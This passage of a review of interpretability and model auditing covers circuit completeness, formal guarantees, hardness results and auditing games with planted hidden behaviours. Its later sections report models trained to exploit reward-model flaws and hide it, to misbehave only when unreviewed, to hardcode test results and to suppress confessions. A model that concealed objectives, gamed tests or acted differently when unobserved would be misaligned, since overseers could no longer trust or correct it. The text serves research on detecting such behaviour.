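A researcher could repeat the step by knocking out the backups and looking for further replacements. But each round tests only one more combination of missing parts, and a model has an enormous number of combinations.

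### A test for completeness

Wang and colleagues proposed a more systematic test. If a model has two identical routes to the right answer, either of which is enough, a circuit containing only the first route is faithful. But if a researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still answers correctly, which shows that the circuit was missing something.

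If F is the score, C the circuit and M the full model, then for every group K of parts in the circuit,

incompleteness score = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small. Even if K contains only whole heads, 26 heads form about 67 million groups, so Wang and colleagues tested a selection. Ten random groups gave small scores, as did removing each class of heads, such as all the name movers. By those tests the circuit looked complete.

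Wang and colleagues then built ten more groups one part at a time, choosing parts to make the incompleteness score as large as possible. The worst group scored 3.09, 87% of the full model's original performance. These groups usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers had no explanation for them.

The test's result therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose the groups. The survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the test as removing random parts of the circuit. The GPT-2 circuit passed that version.

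Faithfulness was a poor guide to completeness here. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the larger circuit did, but it was less complete when tested on random groups and whole classes. On the deliberately chosen groups, both circuits did about equally badly.

A circuit could pass the test for every possible group and still be incomplete. The groups contain only parts of the circuit, so the test never removes one outside part without the others. It can therefore miss two outside heads that have equal and opposite effects. Wang and colleagues also searched only attention heads, although the model could not do the task when they removed all its neuron layers after the first.

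The sentences also limit the test, because Wang and colleagues generated them from 15 templates. They used their understanding of the circuit to write harder examples, adding a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day" that repeats the right name. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time on these, compared with less than 1% on ordinary sentences. This is evidence that they understood part of the mechanism. But some heads attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that never occurs in the sentences used to find and test the circuit.

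### When the smallest circuit omits a route

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has six nodes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines the nodes with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x₂ |
| v2 and v3 | x₁ |
| v4 and v5 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
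| v6 | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

Nodes v2 and v3 cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the output is always x₂. If a researcher keeps only v1 and sets the other nodes to 0, the output is still x₂. Node v1 alone is therefore a faithful circuit, and no faithful circuit is smaller.

But v2 and v4 together also compute x₂, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. For example, if both inputs are 1, then v2 is 1, v4 is 0, and their XOR is 1, which equals x₂. A search for the smallest circuit returns v1 and omits this second circuit.

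The network has more routes than these two. Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 give the right output for every input. Five of those contain no unnecessary nodes: v1 alone, and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. No node belongs to all five, so studying only one of these circuits could not reveal a node that every route needs.

The completeness test doesn't reveal the second route either. Removing v1 from the circuit leaves nothing, so the output is 0. Removing v1 from the full network also gives 0, because the other nodes cancel. The scores match exactly, so v1 passes the test.

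Whether v1 is complete depends on what an auditor wants to know. It accounts for the output of the network as it stands, since v3 and v5 cancel the second route. But if someone disabled v1, v3 and v5, then v2 and v4 would restore the original output. That route would matter to an auditor who worries that further training could bring back a disabled capability.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that different ways of analysing the same behaviour in real language models can produce several distinct circuits. Finding one of these circuits again with the same method would provide little evidence about the others.

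### Four kinds of minimality

Even the word "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, from weakest to strongest:

| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2 and v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2 and v4 |
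| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The full network is only quasi-minimal because removing v1 breaks it but removing v6 does not. Removing any one component from the circuit of v1, v2 and v3 breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which works on its own.

Many automated searches start with the whole model and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal that does little damage. If such a search repeats until no single component can be removed without too much damage, the result is locally minimal. It could still contain a pair of components that cancel each other. Stronger kinds of minimality exclude such pairs, but they don't help find other routes through the model that produce the same behavior.

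### Guarantees over a region of inputs

Hadad and colleagues also replace tests on sampled inputs with proofs that cover a continuous region. The region might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most a small amount ε. A circuit is input-robust if, for every input z in the region,

| circuit's output on z − model's output on z | ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference the researcher will accept. The components outside the circuit stay at fixed values, such as zero.

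A second guarantee, patching robustness, covers the choice of those fixed values. The circuit must stay within δ of the model on the example images when the other components take any combination of values they could have on some input in the region. This is much stronger than requiring the circuit to work when the other components are set to zero or to their averages.

To check input robustness, the researchers join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network that takes one input and returns both outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the outputs never differ by more than δ. It calculates the range of values each layer can produce. For example, if a neuron's input lies between −1 and 3, its output after ReLU lies between 0 and 3.

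These ranges can be too wide to settle the question. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being active or inactive, and calculates tighter ranges for each. It may find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time. For patching robustness, the model and the circuit receive different inputs, and the model's activations replace those of the components outside the circuit.

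The search removes components one by one and keeps a removal only if the verifier can certify what remains. Hadad and colleagues compared this with an ordinary search that checks only the sampled images. These are the average results for input robustness:

| Task | Components in network | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Certified circuit | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
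| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every certified circuit is robust by construction, while ordinary circuits passed the patching robustness check in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the task and on whether the search used zeros or averages. Certified circuits needed at most about three extra components on average, but certification took thousands of times as long as the ordinary searches, which took less than a second.

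Certification becomes less informative as the input region grows. When pixels in the digit images could change by 0.01, the average certified circuit used about half of the 31 neurons. When they could change by 0.05, it used about 29. A circuit that large is easy to trust but explains very little, because it includes almost the whole network.

The networks are also tiny. The digit network has 10,479 parameters. Its components are neurons, while those in the other networks are convolutional filters, which detect patterns across an image. Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues say that transformers, the type of network behind language models, remain a major challenge.

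These guarantees show that one circuit agrees with the model throughout a region, and in some cases that it has no unnecessary parts. They do not show that the search found every route. In the toy network, v1 could meet both guarantees even if the search never reported v2 and v4.

### Ruling out a separate route

Another part of Hadad and colleagues' theory could support a limited form of completeness. It concerns conditions under which faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. When this holds, if removing a group of components from the model leaves an unfaithful remainder, then no circuit within that remainder can be faithful. If one were, adding the rest of the remainder to it would keep it faithful, so the whole remainder would be faithful too.

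A researcher could apply this to a circuit a search has already found. If the model without that circuit is not faithful, no completely separate circuit can be faithful. This check needs only one query to the verifier.

The toy network shows why the condition matters. In it, v2 and v4 form a second route, but removing v1 makes the network output 0, which wrongly suggests that no other route exists. Faithfulness isn't monotonic there, because v1 works alone but stops working when v2 is added.

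Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and activations from different inputs can be freely combined. The last condition means that if one component takes a value on one input and another component takes a value on a second input, some single input must produce both values. This is hard to satisfy in a layered network, where earlier activations determine later ones.

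Even with monotonicity, the check would not find routes that share a component with the known circuit. It would also miss a separate route that works on only part of the region, and that part could contain the dangerous trigger.

Hadad and colleagues use this idea to prove how small a circuit can be, rather than to check completeness. They call a group of components a blocking set if every faithful circuit must contain at least one of them. Blocking sets therefore put a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. In tests on individual digit images, they searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some circuits were exactly as small as the resulting limit, which proves that no smaller circuit would be faithful.

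### How hard the search is

Faster computers alone are unlikely to make it practical to prove that a circuit search is complete for large models. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed how the computation needed to answer different questions about circuits grows with network size. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are also a component of transformers.

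Most of these results depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time proportional to some fixed power of their size. NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly. If P ≠ NP, some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

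Other results concern problems in which one quantity, such as the size of the circuit, stays small, and they assume that FPT ≠ W[1]. Under this assumption, for example, no algorithm can find k people who all know one another in a group of n with a running time in which the power of n stays fixed as k grows, even if the algorithm is allowed to take extremely long for large k.

| Question about a network | Result | Assumption needed to rule out a fast method |
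|---|---|---|
| Does a faithful circuit of a given size exist for one input? | NP-complete, among the hardest problems in NP | P ≠ NP |
| Does one exist for all inputs? | Complete for a class believed to be harder than NP | P ≠ NP |
| Does a small circuit or a shallow network make the search easy? | No (W[1]-hard) | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| How many faithful circuits of limited size exist for one input? | At least as hard as the search for one | P ≠ NP |
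| Does a small group of neurons overlap every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Can any few neurons in a chosen set go without changing the output for one input? | As hard as proving that an NP problem has no solution | P ≠ NP |

The counting result matters for completeness because an auditor who has found ten circuits wants to know whether the total is ten or ten thousand. If P ≠ NP, there is no fast way to answer the general version of that question. Adolfi and colleagues also show that several kinds of approximation are intractable for many of these questions, so accepting an almost-smallest circuit does not avoid the difficulty.

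A circuit can match the model on every prompt in a dataset but fail on others, which may explain some misleading results in practice. Checking that a circuit matches the model on all inputs is a harder type of problem than checking it on one. Researchers can translate the one-input question into a standard logic problem, for which good software exists, but Adolfi and colleagues' result makes an efficient translation of the all-input version unlikely.

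Researchers can still answer some easier, useful questions, such as whether any few neurons in a small chosen set can be removed. A set of 20 has about a million subsets, so a researcher could test every combination on one input. This could uncover backup components within the set, but it would not search the thousands or millions of components outside it.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is also easy for a single input. A researcher puts the neurons in order and searches for a point where removing one more neuron destroys the behaviour. The first check removes the first half of the neurons. If the behaviour survives, the next check removes more, and if it doesn't, the next check removes fewer. Each check halves the range left to search, so a million neurons require only about 20 checks, but the resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of thousands of unnecessary neurons.

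Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated searches succeed because they solve the easier problem of finding a circuit that works and has at least one necessary part. These properties make the circuit resemble the result researchers wanted, but it may still have superfluous parts or fail on new inputs.

These hardness results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient search can succeed on every possible model, because someone could have scrambled the model's weights.

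### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another assumption that researchers had often used to show that problems are hard. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that a list of conditions holds, each involving three variables. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains OpenAI's refutation, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate one.

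None of the results in the table depends on this hypothesis. The new algorithms still take more than polynomial time, so P ≠ NP remains an open question and the NP-hardness results stand. NP-hardness alone does not imply that a circuit search needs exponential time, and a claim that it does would lose its support if it relied on the hypothesis.

The result for small circuits and shallow networks is less secure than before. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the time needed to find k mutual acquaintances among n people grows as n raised to a power that increases with k, and therefore that FPT ≠ W[1]. That argument no longer holds because the hypothesis has been refuted. FPT ≠ W[1] could still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, refuting a hypothesis does not refute its consequences.

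The new 3-SAT algorithm may not speed up circuit searches. Suppose that translating a question about 1,000 neurons into 3-SAT takes a million variables. Checking every set of neurons directly would take 2^1000 checks, which is already infeasible, but a method only slightly faster than trying every assignment of a million variables could take even longer. Fortnow notes that the algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

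### Proofs that include the unexplained parts

An auditor could also try to prove a statement about the whole model, using a circuit as a guide. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers with one layer and one attention head, which receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The 151 models they trained were right 99.92% of the time on average.

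The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number that is one lower, then copies what it attends to. This explanation leaves out some smaller effects, including the effects of the numbers' order.

A proof cannot assume that an unexplained part of a model is zero or average. It has to give that part the most damaging values within whatever limits the researchers can prove, so a poor explanation produces a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Ordinary ablation doesn't check this worst case. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of order on attention to zero, average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the effect doesn't matter.

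One proof simply runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof considers only the largest number, the last number and one other at a time, and assumes the worst possible order. That leaves at most 262,144 combinations. The third saves more work by summarising how the parts behave, but the summaries lose detail, so the proof must allow for the worst effect the missing detail could have.

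Small changes to a proof can drastically change the accuracy it guarantees. Gross and colleagues tried a simplified description of the path that bypasses the attention head, a path that contributes very little to the model's answers. They could guarantee 63.3% accuracy when they put a tight limit on the resulting error, but only 0.0003% for the same models when the limit was looser.

Unexplained effects are especially damaging when there are many. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and each of ten unexplained terms moves the lead up or down by 1. If the directions are random, the right answer stays ahead about 95% of the time. A proof without information about the directions must allow for a loss of 10 points, so it cannot guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of small errors as a key obstacle to proofs about larger models.

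The Alignment Research Center later developed a method that works from a network's weights. It estimates how such effects combine instead of assuming the worst case, but its guarantee does not cover trained networks.

Compact proofs avoid one weakness of circuit searches, because their guarantees hold even if researchers overlook a backup route. However, they don't list the routes, and they need a precise score for the behaviour. Correctness is easy to define for finding the largest of four numbers, but much harder to define for responding to a request for help with a dangerous experiment.

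The proofs also guarantee average performance, so an accuracy of at least 95.3% allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. If someone had trained a model to fail on one secret combination of four numbers, even a guarantee of 99.9999% could still hold. Checking every input would find the combination, but with eight numbers instead of four, there would be 16.8 million times as many inputs to check.

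## How often do audits find behaviour that was planted?

Measuring an audit's recall requires knowing how many hidden behaviours a model has, and nobody knows this for an ordinary model. Researchers can instead train known behaviours into models and measure how many of them auditors find without being told what they are. This tests the whole audit, from choosing inputs to interpreting the evidence, and requires no assumptions about gradients, dictionaries or circuits. But the result applies to other behaviours only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

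### From image triggers to hidden objectives

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger is present. One made the model more likely to label a picture "cicada" if the picture contained a fork.

Researchers tested nine tools for helping people identify the triggers, along with a combination of all nine. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that crowdworkers choosing from eight options identified the trojans 49% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, so if the crowdworkers recognised some triggers and guessed the rest, they recognised about 42%. The competition also included four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), which came closer to a real audit, where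 nobody supplies a list of options. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* reports that combinations of tools had done better than any single tool, and that triggers based on an image's style had been the hardest to discover.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a similar test, called an auditing game, on a language model. Four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku without knowing its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it acquired this objective. The model's training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 things reward models supposedly prefer,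 such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the planted objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success depended on access to the model's training data, which an outside auditor may not have. Four teams are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If 25% of such teams could find the objective, there would still be about a 5% chance that at least three out of four would succeed. Testing more teams would make the estimate more precise, but only for this one objective.

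### Fifty-six models with 14 behaviours

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so for large comparisons Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary replies. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

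Each behaviour was planted in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

The resulting models often confessed when asked, which would make an audit too easy. The researchers therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions, rewrote the replies to remove the admissions and trained the models on the rewritten versions. They used either ordinary supervised training or KTO, a method that also trains the model against the original confessions and that reduced confessions further. Two ways of planting and two ways of discouraging confession gave four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

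The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model over several turns and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. There were 16 runs for each model and tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
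| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely by training method. Across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with supervised anti-confession training, but in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. On the second group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points.

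Text completion had success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. Each of the four groups contains 14 models, so the overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of about 31% on the transcript-trained ones. An auditor who relied on the 58% figure without knowing how a behaviour arose could be wrong by almost a factor of two.

Repeating an audit also helps less than its average success rate suggests, because some behaviours are harder to find than others. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs but undue deference to users in only 17 of 64. If an agent found half of all behaviours every time and each of the others in 16% of runs, its average would be 58%. A second run would raise recall to only about 65%, compared with 82% if every behaviour had a 58% chance of being found in each run.

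The benchmark measures recall more thoroughly than false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one. The agent also gets ten guesses, which makes success easier, and an auditor would have to check all ten.

These models can also behave unusually in ways that nobody planted. While checking transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues found that many KTO models sometimes continued past their own reply and made up the user's next message. They traced this to faulty training data, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The known total of 14 therefore covers only the behaviours they meant to plant.

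### Why black-box tools did best

The three most successful tools were black-box tools, which do not examine the model's internals. One forced the assistant's reply to begin with chosen words. The other two got the model to produce text outside its usual role as an assistant. The training against confessions applied to the assistant's replies, so a model might still reveal information when it writes the user's side of a conversation or continues a plain document. Text completion worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviours from plain documents.

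With ordinary chat, the agent rarely found that one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no tool that examined the model's internals helped. When the model wrote users' messages, some of its imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both of which had supervised anti-confession training.

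When the agent had to write its own prompts, these methods did no better than ordinary chat, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. Success rates rose when a second model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the replies together. Without this help, the agent did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The white-box tools, which read or change activations, included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering (adding a vector to the activations) and the logit lens (converting a middle layer's activations into predicted words). Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, were among the more useful. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with supervised anti-confession training, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

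A tool can find relevant evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is that tools can distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating.

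An agent can also have the right evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder returned latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during conversations. Petri's summaries described this change directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Researchers who scored only the tool might count these cases as successes, even though the audits missed the behaviours.

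Interpretability helped in some cases. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, and activation oracles raised them to 14. But Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model and 11 others to develop and tune their tools, so the improvement may be larger than it would be on an unfamiliar model.

### Describing activations in words

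Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool in which one copy of a model describes an activation in ordinary text and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. A sparse autoencoder also tries to rebuild activations, but it must express them with a fixed list of latents. A written description can combine words freely, so a rare concept doesn't need its own latent.

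Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool by having an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model from the 2025 auditing game. To win, the agent had to find the model's odd habits and also establish that the model knew they exploited documented flaws in reward models.

Without access to the model's training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

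Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for reward-model bias in general. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on text that included the fictional Oxford study, but failed with one trained without it. This fits the evidence from biological weapons and refusals that a dictionary's training text affects which concepts get a latent.

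The new tool's training text didn't mention the Oxford study either. But both of its parts started as copies of the model under audit, so they already contained information about the study, and training seems to have made some of it readable.

A win rate of 12% to 15% is a large improvement on less than 3%, but at least 85% of audits still failed. If repeated audits were independent, an auditor would need about 19 to 24 of them for a 95% chance of at least one win. The auditor would then have to recognise the correct report among many wrong ones.

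Descriptions can also contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and check them by other methods. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor working on long conversations would have to choose which tokens to describe.

The researchers used a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned individual habits but not the underlying objective.

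Some auditors could also use an easier method, searching the model's pretraining text. Agents that could do this often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. The new tool brought no further benefit in those audits. But searching the text works only if the cause of a behaviour is written in it.

### Limited-parameter finetuning

An auditor can also test for a suspected behaviour by measuring how easily the model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need fewer changes to show it everywhere. They compare

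recovered elicitability = score after training a share p of the parameters / score after training all of them

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. If p is too small, no model learns it. If p is too large, every model does, so the useful range lies in between.

The researchers first built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review their replies. One, for example, ignored dangers that a user had mentioned. Five control models always behaved well. Prompting failed to distinguish the two groups, even with ten attempts to draw out each hidden behaviour and 100 replies per attempt. After limited training on 5% of the parameters, all five models with hidden behaviours showed them more strongly than their controls did.

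The training examples left out the instruction that triggered the behaviour, so the method can work when an auditor doesn't know the trigger. Sampling and average-effect measurements could miss a behaviour hidden behind a password, but this test could still detect it. The auditor still has to guess the kind of behaviour and provide examples of it, and the test doesn't reveal the trigger.

Kane and colleagues then tested AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B with training examples that were related to the planted behaviours but not identical. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and favoured rapid deployment. Seven of the models learned these related behaviours more readily than the original Qwen3-14B.

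Those seven were the models that passed screening, out of 13. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. The six that failed included models with secret loyalty to Russia, subtle self-promotion and excessive deference. The screening ensured that each test model had the planted behaviour, but it also removed weak or subtle cases that an auditor might find hardest. The result is therefore evidence of recall only for behaviours that are strong once triggered.

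Kane and colleagues state that they haven't established how often the method misses behaviours or raises false alarms. They also didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### What 14 successes out of 14 would prove

Suppose an audit finds all 14 planted behaviours, and that these are independent tests. As with the rule of three, the upper limit on the miss rate m comes from setting the chance of a perfect score, (1 − m)¹⁴, equal to 5%:

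m = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19

The audit could therefore miss up to about 19% of similar behaviours and still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. The same calculation gives these limits for other perfect scores:

| Independent behaviours, all found | Upper limit on miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 56 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss would raise the upper limit on the miss rate considerably, to about 30% for finding 13 out of 14. Kane and colleagues' seven successes on AuditBench are consistent with a miss rate of up to 35%, even for behaviours that would pass their screening.

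AuditBench has 56 models, but they don't provide 56 independent tests. An auditor who thinks of asking about AI regulation may find that behaviour in all four versions, while one who never thinks of it may miss all four. A standard approximation for such groups is

effective number of tests = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of models, k is the number of models sharing each behaviour and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 56 models in groups of four, the effective number is 56 if ρ is 0 and 14 if ρ is 1. At a correlation of 0.5 it is about 22, so finding all 56 would allow a miss rate of up to about 13%.

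Repeated runs add even less, because running the same audit on the same model 16 times mainly measures how much luck affects that audit and provides little information about a fifteenth behaviour. If all 896 runs (16 on each of 56 models) succeeded, treating them as independent would give a limit of about 0.3%, but runs on the same model aren't independent evidence about new behaviours.

Average success rates have the same limitation. If success rates vary between behaviours with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, an average over 14 behaviours has a standard error of about 9 points, however many runs each behaviour gets. Comparisons between tools can be more precise because every tool is tested on the same 14 behaviours.

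Even 299 different behaviours would support a 1% limit only for the population they came from. Researchers usually choose behaviours they can describe, demonstrate and recognise, so a random sample from a list of these would still leave out any that nobody knew how to describe.

### Do the rates carry over to natural behaviour?

Auditors can use planted behaviours to estimate how many natural ones they missed, using the capture-recapture method. Suppose an audit finds 80% of the planted behaviours in a model, along with 12 natural ones. If natural behaviours are equally easy to find, the model has about 15 of them, and 3 remain hidden. If they are half as easy to find, the audit found only 40% of them, so the model has about 30, and 18 remain hidden. The auditor can't determine from the planted behaviours which estimate is right.

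Some planted behaviours are probably too easy to find. Developers usually plant them by narrow finetuning, which is further training on a small range of text concentrated on the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does when a behaviour develops gradually. In earlier work on models trained to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor could look for concepts active inside the model but absent from the conversation.

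Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how easily auditors find a planted behaviour. They used three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted these in two models of about a billion parameters, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that different versions of the same behaviour appeared at similar rates. Differences in how easily auditors found them should therefore come mostly from the training method.

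How often audits found a planted behaviour depended heavily on how it was planted. Szablewski and colleagues sometimes mixed the behaviour into one of the original training stages instead of adding it afterwards, which often made it harder to find. They also trained new models on the replies of models that already had a planted behaviour. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models, but only 16.3% for the new ones. They suggest that the unnatural style of the original training text left a trace in the directly trained models, and that the new models did not inherit this trace.

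Diluting the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text gave less consistent results. Activation oracles did substantially worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. Rankings of the training methods also changed between behaviours and between the two base models. A recall rate therefore applies to a specific combination of tool, behaviour, model and training method. The models were also far smaller than those in a real safety audit, and the behaviours were benign.

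AuditBench's training against confessions could instead lower its rates, because a natural behaviour that a model does not hide might be easier to find by ordinary questioning than a planted one with the same trigger. The rates are therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on recall for natural behaviours.

Limited-parameter finetuning has had some success with behaviours that nobody planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. After training 5% of the available parameters, Kane and colleagues measured a recovered elicitability of 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that don't. But other researchers had already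 found both the false claims and the distress, and two successes are too few to estimate recall.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of natural behaviours, starting with unexpected replies to real users' prompts. They instead tested whether interpretability tools could help an agent predict which prompt edits would change the behaviour.

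In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, which suggests that the names "max" and "min" caused the error.

The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions. A prompt change counted as having an effect if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. One agent saw only the conversation. Others could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, but could not run the changed prompt. None of the tools improved predictions on either of two target models. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead of Claude.

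The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the questions about effective changes. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with auditing games. A planted objective can show up inside the model as something unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary detail of the prompt.

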